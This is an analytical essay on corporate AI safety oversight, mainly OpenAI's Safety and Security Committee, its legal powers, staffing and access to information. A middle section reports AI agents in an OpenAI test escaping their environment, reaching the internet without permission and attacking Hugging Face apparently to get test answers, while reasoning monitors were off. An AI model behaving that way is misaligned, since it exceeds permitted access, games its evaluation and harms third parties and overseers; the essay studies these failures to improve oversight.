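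The former Axon board members still published their report on Taser drones in January 2023. It recommended accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any use of force. Axon appeared to have removed the board's earlier recommendations and reports from its website. At least one report is still available from the Policing Project, so members of such a body would be wise to keep copies of their work outside the control of the organization that set it up.

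Employees usually risk more by dissenting than outside advisers, most of whom have a university or another employer to go back to. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, lost her job in early 2026, soon after raising concerns about the erotic chats, according to TechRadar. OpenAI says this had nothing to do with her objections and cites an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but her departure may still have made other employees more careful about objecting.

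A leak lets members stay while the public learns what they think. This is roughly what happened at OpenAI, although the Journal's sources were anonymous and may not have been members. But a company that suspects its advisers of leaking has a reason to tell them less, and the public gets a memorable phrase instead of the full argument. Axon's former members, by contrast, published their reasoning, so readers could judge it.

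A right to publish would let members disagree openly without leaking or leaving. Axon's board had something close to this. The company had promised regular reports on its work, and members were writing one about the drone when Smith made his announcement. OpenAI made no such promise in the blog post announcing the council, so if the council objects again, the public may again learn of it only through a leak.

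## How an advisory committee gained the right to stop releases: OpenAI, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's well-being council could object to erotic chats but had no formal power to delay them. The company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also had no formal power to delay releases when it started in May 2024. Seventeen months later it had the right to halt a release, and two state attorneys general had made that right a condition of letting OpenAI restructure.

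### The advisory committee of May 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike left the company. They had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", as Morris reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (2024). OpenAI then dissolved the team.

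On 28 May the board announced the SSC in a blog post (OpenAI, 2024). The committee was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Its members were four directors (board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine, including Altman, therefore worked for the company they were reviewing. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

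The insiders probably helped the committee understand OpenAI's models, but the five employees had to judge the company's safety work alongside their own chief executive. OpenAI promised to publish only the recommendations the board adopted, so the board could reject one without outsiders knowing. The committee rates 0 each for decision rights, budget and continuity at this date.

### The oversight committee of September 2024

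In September, after the 90-day review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Altman and Taylor left, and the announcement named no employees as members. OpenAI presented the change as one of the SSC's own recommendations, made while Altman was still a member.

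The new committee would receive briefings on the safety tests of major models and approve the criteria for launching them. It would also oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. This wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a release alone or only together with the board. Either way, a board can usually overrule its own committee, and Altman was still a director.

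The committee's exact powers are in a resolution that all the directors signed on 15 September and that OpenAI has never published. Based on the public text, the committee rates 2 for decisions about releases. It remains at 0 for budget and for continuity, the latter because the directors could presumably have reversed the resolution with another unpublished one.

### The nonprofit and the company it controls

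OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary completely. The SSC was a committee of that board, so its authority covered the whole enterprise.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Such a company can pay its investors like any other, but its directors must balance the stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would have run the business, while the nonprofit became a minority shareholder that supported health care, education and science. A safety committee left in the nonprofit would have had no models to oversee. If OpenAI had moved the committee to the company, its members would have had to weigh safety against profit.

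OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different one on 28 October. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. Special shares give the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also received 26 percent of the ordinary stock, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

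### Why the attorneys general had leverage

An ordinary company can usually reorganise without asking an attorney general, but OpenAI was moving a charity's assets. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in California, where OpenAI is based. Either attorney general could have gone to court over the reorganisation.

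Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2024. It took more than a year, and she hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis to help (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In September 2025, after meeting OpenAI's lawyers, Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta warned of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers (Associated Press, *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, 2025). Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI about a week earlier.

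OpenAI never conceded that its plans were unlawful. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was complying fully with its legal obligations. Because the parties settled, no court decided how much the attorneys general could have demanded.

The attorneys general's threat to object was strong by the earlier test, (p − q) × L > C. They were fairly likely to object if OpenAI refused the conditions (p) and would drop the objection if it accepted them (q). The possible loss (L) was large because OpenAI wanted the new structure to raise capital. The burden of the conditions on the SSC (C) was small because OpenAI already had the committee. In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter says the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already held.

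Other critics had much less leverage. Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing OpenAI, asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The attorney general refused, according to the *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) that OpenAI filed in Musk's own case. So the SSC's new protection depends heavily on whether two public officials want to enforce it.

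### What the memorandum binds

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is closer to a contract than to a statement of good intentions, which is all that some memoranda are. It sets out terms that the parties "agreed" and sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Unlike Pfizer's integrity agreement, it doesn't expire, and it ends only if both sides consent in writing.

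In return, the attorney general promised not to object to the restructuring. That promise depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information, so a serious omission could reopen the matter. But the memorandum, unlike a corporate integrity agreement, sets no penalties in advance. Bonta or a successor would have to prove a breach and ask a judge for a remedy.

The agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. The business is not a party, so the promises apply to it through the nonprofit's control, the business's certificate of incorporation (its basic legal document) and separate contracts. Delaware instead issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same conditions.

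Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, thinks the attorneys general can sue over a breach of either document. He said in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that stockholders with at least 2 percent of the company might also be able to sue if its directors put profit ahead of safety. But such investors would rarely want to sue over decisions that made them money.

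### The clauses on the committee

The mission-only clause requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". Whitmer's coalition, Not For Private Gain, had warned in May 2025 that directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless the certificate of incorporation gave them one. The certificate now gives them that duty on those issues.

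A director is therefore not allowed to argue that a two-month delay would cost too much revenue. But a director could still argue that the delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead, which would be bad for humanity. Some people at AI companies sincerely believe this. An attorney general would find it very hard to prove that a director who made the argument was really thinking about the share price.

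The committee stays in the nonprofit, where its members owe their duty to the mission. Since the company is now a separate corporation with its own board, the committee also needs legal authority over it. The memorandum provides this by requiring a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. OpenAI must provide the attorney general with the contract and any important amendments.

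The SSC's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and must receive everything the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety. Neither agreement bars the SSC's other members from serving on the company's board.

The strongest clause lets the SSC require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI writes those thresholds, so without these words it could have answered an objection by showing that the model had passed the company's tests. But the clause mentions only releases, so it leaves open whether the SSC can stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally, which can also be dangerous.

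The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority, but it doesn't need the attorney general's consent. The clause sets no minimum notice period, whereas a sale of control of the company or a change to its mission requires 21 days' notice. Removing the power to halt releases would still break the memorandum, under which the committee "will continue to have" that power, but smaller changes might be allowed.

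The company must provide the nonprofit with the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This support could be very useful to the SSC, but the right to it belongs to the nonprofit as a whole, and the memorandum doesn't set aside any money or employees for the committee.

The agreements also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the SSC. California's agreement specifies a "current" director, which would have reduced the overlap between the two boards by one person, but Christiano was new. Delaware's version omits the word "current". *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the company, counted nine of the Foundation's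 11 directors still on both boards after the appointment.

Finally, the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but the report doesn't have to mention the SSC. The memorandum also entitles the attorney general to regular meetings with senior people from the company and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee, but not with the SSC, so the attorney general would have to ask to find out whether the SSC had ever objected to a model.

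### The documents the public can't read

The contract that defines the approval right may matter more than any of these clauses, but OpenAI has not published it. It should specify which actions need approval and what happens if the company acts without approval. OpenAI has also not published the September 2024 resolution or the agreement on staff and support. Almost a year after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security".

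How much the committee controls depends on what counts as "safety and security." The term clearly covers a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but the plan for erotic chats is a harder case. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's work included the effects of AI on people's mental health, which would probably bring the plan within its reach. But an executive who wanted to avoid a review could call the same plan a question of content policy, and outsiders have no text that would settle the argument.

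There are decent reasons to keep some of this confidential, since a detailed account of security reviews could help attackers and companies rarely publish contracts with their affiliates. But neither reason seems strong enough to justify hiding a one-paragraph definition. The attorneys general can at least read the contract, so OpenAI can't quietly give them a different definition from the one it gives the committee.

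### How secure the committee's authority is

There is a fairly strong case that the agreements entrench the SSC. Altman can no longer close the committee or remove its veto without risking a lawsuit, and that risk would disappear only if two states lost interest in enforcing the agreements. The mission clause is in the company's certificate, and the company can't change its public purpose without the nonprofit's written approval. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the committee's approval right the most important improvement on the original proposal, although the coalition opposed the restructuring overall.

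Investors have little direct power over the committee. Holders of two-thirds of the company's stock can remove its directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they can't remove anyone from the nonprofit's board. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation held 26 percent, so the other stockholders would have needed about 90 percent of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds without it, which was impossible without Microsoft.

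Doubts about the committee's authority are mostly about who sits on it and on the Foundation's board. In October 2025 seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board, as did three of the SSC's four members. If the committee decides by majority, those three could outvote Kolter, the only member who owes no duty to the company's stockholders. Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the business, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the company's board is almost meaningless, because they would be supervising themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

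OpenAI says it wants the overlap to "avoid fragmented governance", which is a reasonable argument. Directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans early, while a committee of complete outsiders could spend its time asking for documents. A veto may also be easier to enforce when the people who cast it sit on the board that has to accept it. But the chair already gets the information without a seat on the company's board, so OpenAI could have done the same for the other members.

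The agreements also barely cover who can remove the SSC's members. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but gives him none of the protection against removal that members of Facebook's privacy committee have. Unless the unpublished resolution prevents it, the nonprofit's board could probably replace him with another director who is not on the company's board. An attorney general could challenge the replacement as a breach of the directors' duty to the mission, but would need evidence of their motives.

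The Foundation's stake in the company creates a further conflict. At the end of 2025 it was worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If halting a model cut the company's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its ordinary shares alone. The mission-only clause forbids SSC members to consider this loss, since the Foundation is a stockholder too, but they will still know about it.

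The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That fairly described the public record at the time, though Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. CalMatters had asked OpenAI what would keep the Foundation independent and got no reply (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

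On balance, the agreements protect the committee's power much better than they protect its members' independence. A future board that wanted a compliant SSC could choose members who were unlikely to use the veto, so it would have little reason to weaken the veto itself.

### What moved the ratings

| Date | Document | Decisions about releases | Budget | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Blog post creating the committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
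| September 2024 | Announcement of the new oversight committee | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | California memorandum and Delaware statement | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The rating of 3 for releases depends on the unpublished documents giving the full board no right to overrule the SSC. The memorandum does not mention such a right, but if the documents contain one, the rating drops to 2. Decisions about training or internal use have no rating because the public texts are too vague. Budget stays at 0 because the charity has not publicly set aside any money for its safety committee, although it is one of the richest in the world.

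OpenAI's own board made the first change, after a public dispute over safety and a review by the committee. The attorneys general made the second, which mainly affected continuity. If Kolter is right that the committee already had its powers, its score on releases rose from 2 to 3 partly because outsiders could now read about those powers.

The SSC gained an outside enforcer only when OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. The crisis of May 2024 had not been enough by itself. The attorneys general already had the same authority over the charity, but no comparable occasion to demand a promise about one committee. The deal that included this promise made the SSC harder to remove, but it also reduced the control that the SSC's parent nonprofit had over the business, from complete command to safety decisions, the appointment of directors and a short list of approvals.

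## Checking staff, information and access: OpenAI's committee in 2026

The SSC began 2026 with the formal power to halt any OpenAI release. But the agreements behind that power assigned the committee no staff, and between releases its members depend largely on OpenAI's managers for information. Both gaps mattered in 2026 because OpenAI's most serious known safety failure that year happened during testing, when no release was waiting for approval.

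### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the restructuring, Kolter described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, that waiting for the answers had delayed those models too, and that OpenAI had not pushed back.

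Kolter testified under oath, so this is better evidence than a company blog post. But OpenAI had an interest in showing that its nonprofit still controlled the business, and Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. His words could equally describe a two-day wait for one more test result or a two-month halt. The absence of pushback may mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the delays were too short for anyone to mind. Axon also gave up face recognition with little resistance, but later fought hard for its drone.

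The requests for data may be more revealing than the formal delays. A company that wants to launch a model needs the committee's approval, so the directors can get information by withholding approval until management provides it. They don't have to know where to look, because management brings the model to them. Between launches, nobody needs anything from the committee, so the directors lose this leverage.

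### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been testing its models' cybersecurity skills, and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an unreleased internal one.

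Several people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble by then. OpenAI described many of these signs in a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises the report, and Not For Private Gain adds further dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents left each other messages on an internal service, and some reached the internet without permission. | An internal team | The team did not understand what the messages meant. |
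| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. | On-call staff, who traced it to the agents | They decided that the test did not need to stop. |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server. | The staff who repaired it | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI did not notice at first. |
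| 21 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. | The public | OpenAI began a review. |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on these tests. In its report, the company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

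OpenAI has not said when the SSC first heard about any of this. The first known mention of the committee's involvement is in a statement of 24 July, quoted in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), in which OpenAI said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The statement came 27 days after the June alert and about two months after the first sightings. The members may have known more, and earlier, than the public record shows.

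There is reason to doubt this, though, because an alert that on-call staff have judged harmless would not normally reach any board. The 2025 agreements entitle Kolter to whatever the company's directors receive about safety, which helps little if the directors receive nothing either.

Letting the test continue after agents had already got out was a safety decision, but the people who made it were far removed within the organization from the committee responsible for safety. The people in the table need not have been careless for this to happen. On-call engineers constantly decide whether an alert is worth interrupting somebody's work, and nobody would expect them to phone a director each time.

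The timing also exposed a limit in the committee's clearest power, which is to halt a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A committee that looks closely at a model only when the company wants to release it could not have caught it either.

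### The inquiry and the August slowdown

OpenAI has not said whether the SSC's "oversight" of the inquiry meant setting its questions and interviewing witnesses, or reading the draft. The published results were fairly candid, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. The committee has published nothing on the matter. By 10 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and OpenAI had not answered press questions about his position, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技. Lawyers often advise silence when lawsuits are likely, so this isn't damning, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the committee pressed anyone.

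The August slowdown raises a similar problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also stopped many research projects involving cybersecurity or its next model, Astra, until they could meet a stricter security standard. These steps slowed OpenAI while it was racing its competitors. OpenAI said they were part of a wider tightening as models became more capable, and not only a reaction to Hugging Face. It resumed the large run on 28 August.

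OpenAI has not said who decided on the slowdown. If the committee ordered it, that would be much stronger evidence of authority than the two delays Kolter described in May. The slowdown would show good judgement by management, but would not be evidence about the committee's authority, if executives decided on it by themselves.

OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain criticised the existing version, from April 2025, for containing no safeguards for a model at the "critical" level of danger. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. That version also left out the committee's power to halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. California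 can penalise OpenAI for breaking this second framework, but it applies largely to models in use outside the company. The legally enforceable rules therefore mostly take effect at release, as does the committee's clearest power.

### The clearance of Astra

OpenAI released Astra in early September, about six weeks after admitting that its models had attacked another company. OpenAI itself had judged that Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. CNMO科技 reports that the SSC has the final say on releases, including this one, which implies that the committee cleared the model. Neither the committee nor OpenAI has published the decision, the reasons for it or any conditions.

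Clearing Astra may well have been right. OpenAI had already delayed the model and tightened its security. The models it sells also have safeguards that many of its experimental ones lack, so a released Astra could be less dangerous than the version its researchers were testing.

OpenAI researchers had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. The tests that went wrong in July had lacked such monitoring, so the committee would have needed to know about the problem before approving the release. It is not publicly known whether it did. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had finished rewriting its framework by then. If it hadn't, the members had to judge the most dangerous model the company had ever offered them without a written standard for such models.

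### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. He then founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. The committee therefore gained a member who can notice what is missing from a technical safety report.

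In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) is unusually blunt for a new director. Christiano argues that rapid AI progress could soon lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Christiano puts the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but warns that these are subjective estimates rather than results from a precise model. Christiano's reason for joining is that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". The statement neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

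OpenAI would be unlikely to have picked someone who holds these views publicly if it wanted a docile committee. Christiano's departure in protest would also be very damaging to OpenAI, which gives Christiano more informal influence than most members. The committee's formal independence changed less. If its other four members are the same as in October 2025, company board members still hold three of the committee's five votes. Christiano is only a non-voting observer on that board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

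Christiano, the new director, also remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, but will take no part there in any model evaluations or any matters concerning OpenAI. This deals sensibly with the conflict of interest, but the committee has still gained another part-time member with a second job.

Christiano writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC is hard to judge by that standard because nearly everything known about its conduct comes from one day of testimony.

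### The deadlines of late October

By appointing Christiano, OpenAI met its duty to add a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move amid the uproar over Hugging Face. The two directors who had joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

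The company's first annual report on its mission was due at about the same time, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in September. The press does not seem to have covered any such report by early December. OpenAI may have missed the deadline, published a report that few people noticed, or counted the year differently.

The coalition had asked OpenAI to explain in the report how the SSC learned of safety incidents, what it did about them, and what staff and money it had, though the agreements don't require any of this.

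### Whether the committee has staff

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the nonprofit had anyone whose job was to help it oversee the company. Every member of the SSC was a part-time director. The nonprofit had no chief executive, and it had made its first full-time hires only in March.

The Foundation may have safety staff it hasn't announced, because assistants to board committees don't usually get press releases. But it did announce the people it hired to run its grants, including a co-founder of OpenAI, and it had good reason to mention safety staff too, particularly after July. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit isn't meant to do, but this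 is still an odd description of a charity whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

The coalition had raised the same concern in November 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly either time. The company may be lending employees to the committee under the unpublished agreement on staff and support. That would help, but those employees' next promotion would depend on the managers whose work they were checking.

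### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. A week later the three wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators, stop making its models harder to monitor, and state clearly how staff may deal with outside safety organisations.

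Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the inquiry. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and Korbak followed the policies in place at the time. Mikita Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Balesni had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Jasmine Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press leak about less monitorable models.

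OpenAI, however, said that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

The accounts clash mainly over whether the rules were clear. Both could be partly true, since a company can have a clear general policy on confidential information but no settled practice for an investigation it has never run. A company also has a legitimate interest in controlling who sees its secrets, and safety staff can't be exempt from those controls. Outsiders have no good way to judge which account is more accurate without the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

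The SSC was better placed to do so. OpenAI had said the committee was overseeing the Hugging Face review, so its members could have found out which rules applied to Korbak's contacts with METR. There is no public sign that OpenAI consulted them before the dismissals or that they answered the letter.

Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they affect what the committee can learn. Balesni had been in touch with board members, so information could evidently reach directors without passing through every layer of management. Such informal contact depends on employees feeling safe. Not For Private Gain lists OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general, and none gives employees a protected way to report to the SSC. An engineer who saw something like the May messages today might reasonably hesitate to write to Kolter.

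### From employee-like access to a pilot

Outside evaluators could give the committee information that doesn't depend on OpenAI's employees. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic, a competitor, had made a similar pledge.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

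Transluce's terms are much narrower than an employee's, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff get access to a handful of models for six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more. OpenAI must approve the individuals involved and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the type that was mainly responsible in July.

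Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

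Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both criticisms. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had also complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

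OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and they can tell the public what OpenAI refused them. The plan is reasonable for a first attempt, because a company that has just suffered a serious breach has grounds for being careful about who can enter its systems. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is worth welcoming even though it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

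The SSC itself gets more access. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can bring disputes to it directly. This appears to be the committee's first regular source of evidence about OpenAI's models from outside the company. The other three assessors may have similar terms.

The SSC is still in a weaker position than Facebook's privacy committee, which must approve the company's decisions to choose or dismiss its assessor. OpenAI made the agreements with its assessors, controls their access and can decline to renew the agreements when the pilots end.

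### Why part-time directors depend on management

In November, on the day OpenAI announced the assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the Foundation. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and then obstructed the state's investigation. It also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knew of only 27 of those cases, according to Xinhua.

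These are allegations, and OpenAI may have good answers to some of them. But the two counts raise the question of whether the SSC's members had seen a list of 27 incidents, a list of 80, or none. If they had seen the full list, they knew for some time that the public had not. Otherwise, they were overseeing safety with less information than investigators later obtained by subpoena.

The lawsuit shows that Bonta is willing to take OpenAI to court. But it rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the 2025 memorandum, so no court is yet testing the committee's powers. The SSC's ratings in December 2026 are therefore unchanged from a year earlier: 3 for decisions about releases, 0 for budget and 3 for continuity. The rating has no scale for information, so a committee can score 3 on decisions even if it hears about most problems too late to decide anything.

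Part-time directors depend on management for a fairly mechanical reason. Before a warning reaches them, somebody has to notice the problem, see that it matters, report it to a manager, and persuade that manager to put it before the board. If each step happens 70 percent of the time (an invented figure), the warning gets through with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

So three out of four warnings would never arrive, even if nobody tried to hide anything. In May the process apparently failed at the second step, and in June at the second or third. The uncertainty over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company denies having disbanded, probably makes such failures more likely because it is less clear who should pass on a warning.

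A reporting rule could remove the steps that depend on judgement. It might require staff to notify the committee within 48 hours whenever an agent leaves its test environment, reaches the internet without permission or obtains credentials it should not have. If everyone followed the rule, noticing the problem would be the only step left in the example, and the chance of a warning getting through would rise from 24 to 70 percent. The May sightings would have required a notice whether or not the team understood them.

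Directors can't read dozens of technical notices between meetings, so the rule would be of little use without staff. Full-time staff could manage the number, since even if all the 80 or so incidents happened within one year, there would be fewer than two a week. The committee should hire the staff and decide whether to dismiss them. They would also need standing access to incident records and test logs, because they can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

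Money is not the obstacle to hiring specialists. Ten of them at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, or 1 percent of the $1 billion the Foundation said in March it would spend over the following year.

Two further rules would deal with problems that arose in 2026. The first would give employees and outside assessors a right to contact the committee directly, and would require OpenAI to get the committee's consent before dismissing anyone who had recently done so. The committee could still consent to the dismissal of someone who leaked secrets, once it had seen the evidence. The second would require OpenAI to get the committee's approval before resuming testing after agents have escaped. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to ask the committee before 7 July, and the members would have had the same leverage over a test that they already have over a release.

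OpenAI could object that this would slow its research and give more people access to sensitive security information. It would do both, though requiring approval only after an escape would leave most experiments unaffected. The committee's staff might also come to see problems as the company does, especially if they spend every day with its engineers and hope to work there later. Fixed terms and a ban on moving straight to the company would reduce this risk but also make the jobs harder to fill.

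## Judging a body that has just been announced: the White House Accord's safety teams and auditors

OpenAI's committee had been running for more than two years by late 2026, so outsiders could judge it partly by what it had done. A newly announced body has no record, so a forecaster has to rely on its founding document and the history of similar bodies.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December.

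### The incidents behind the Accord

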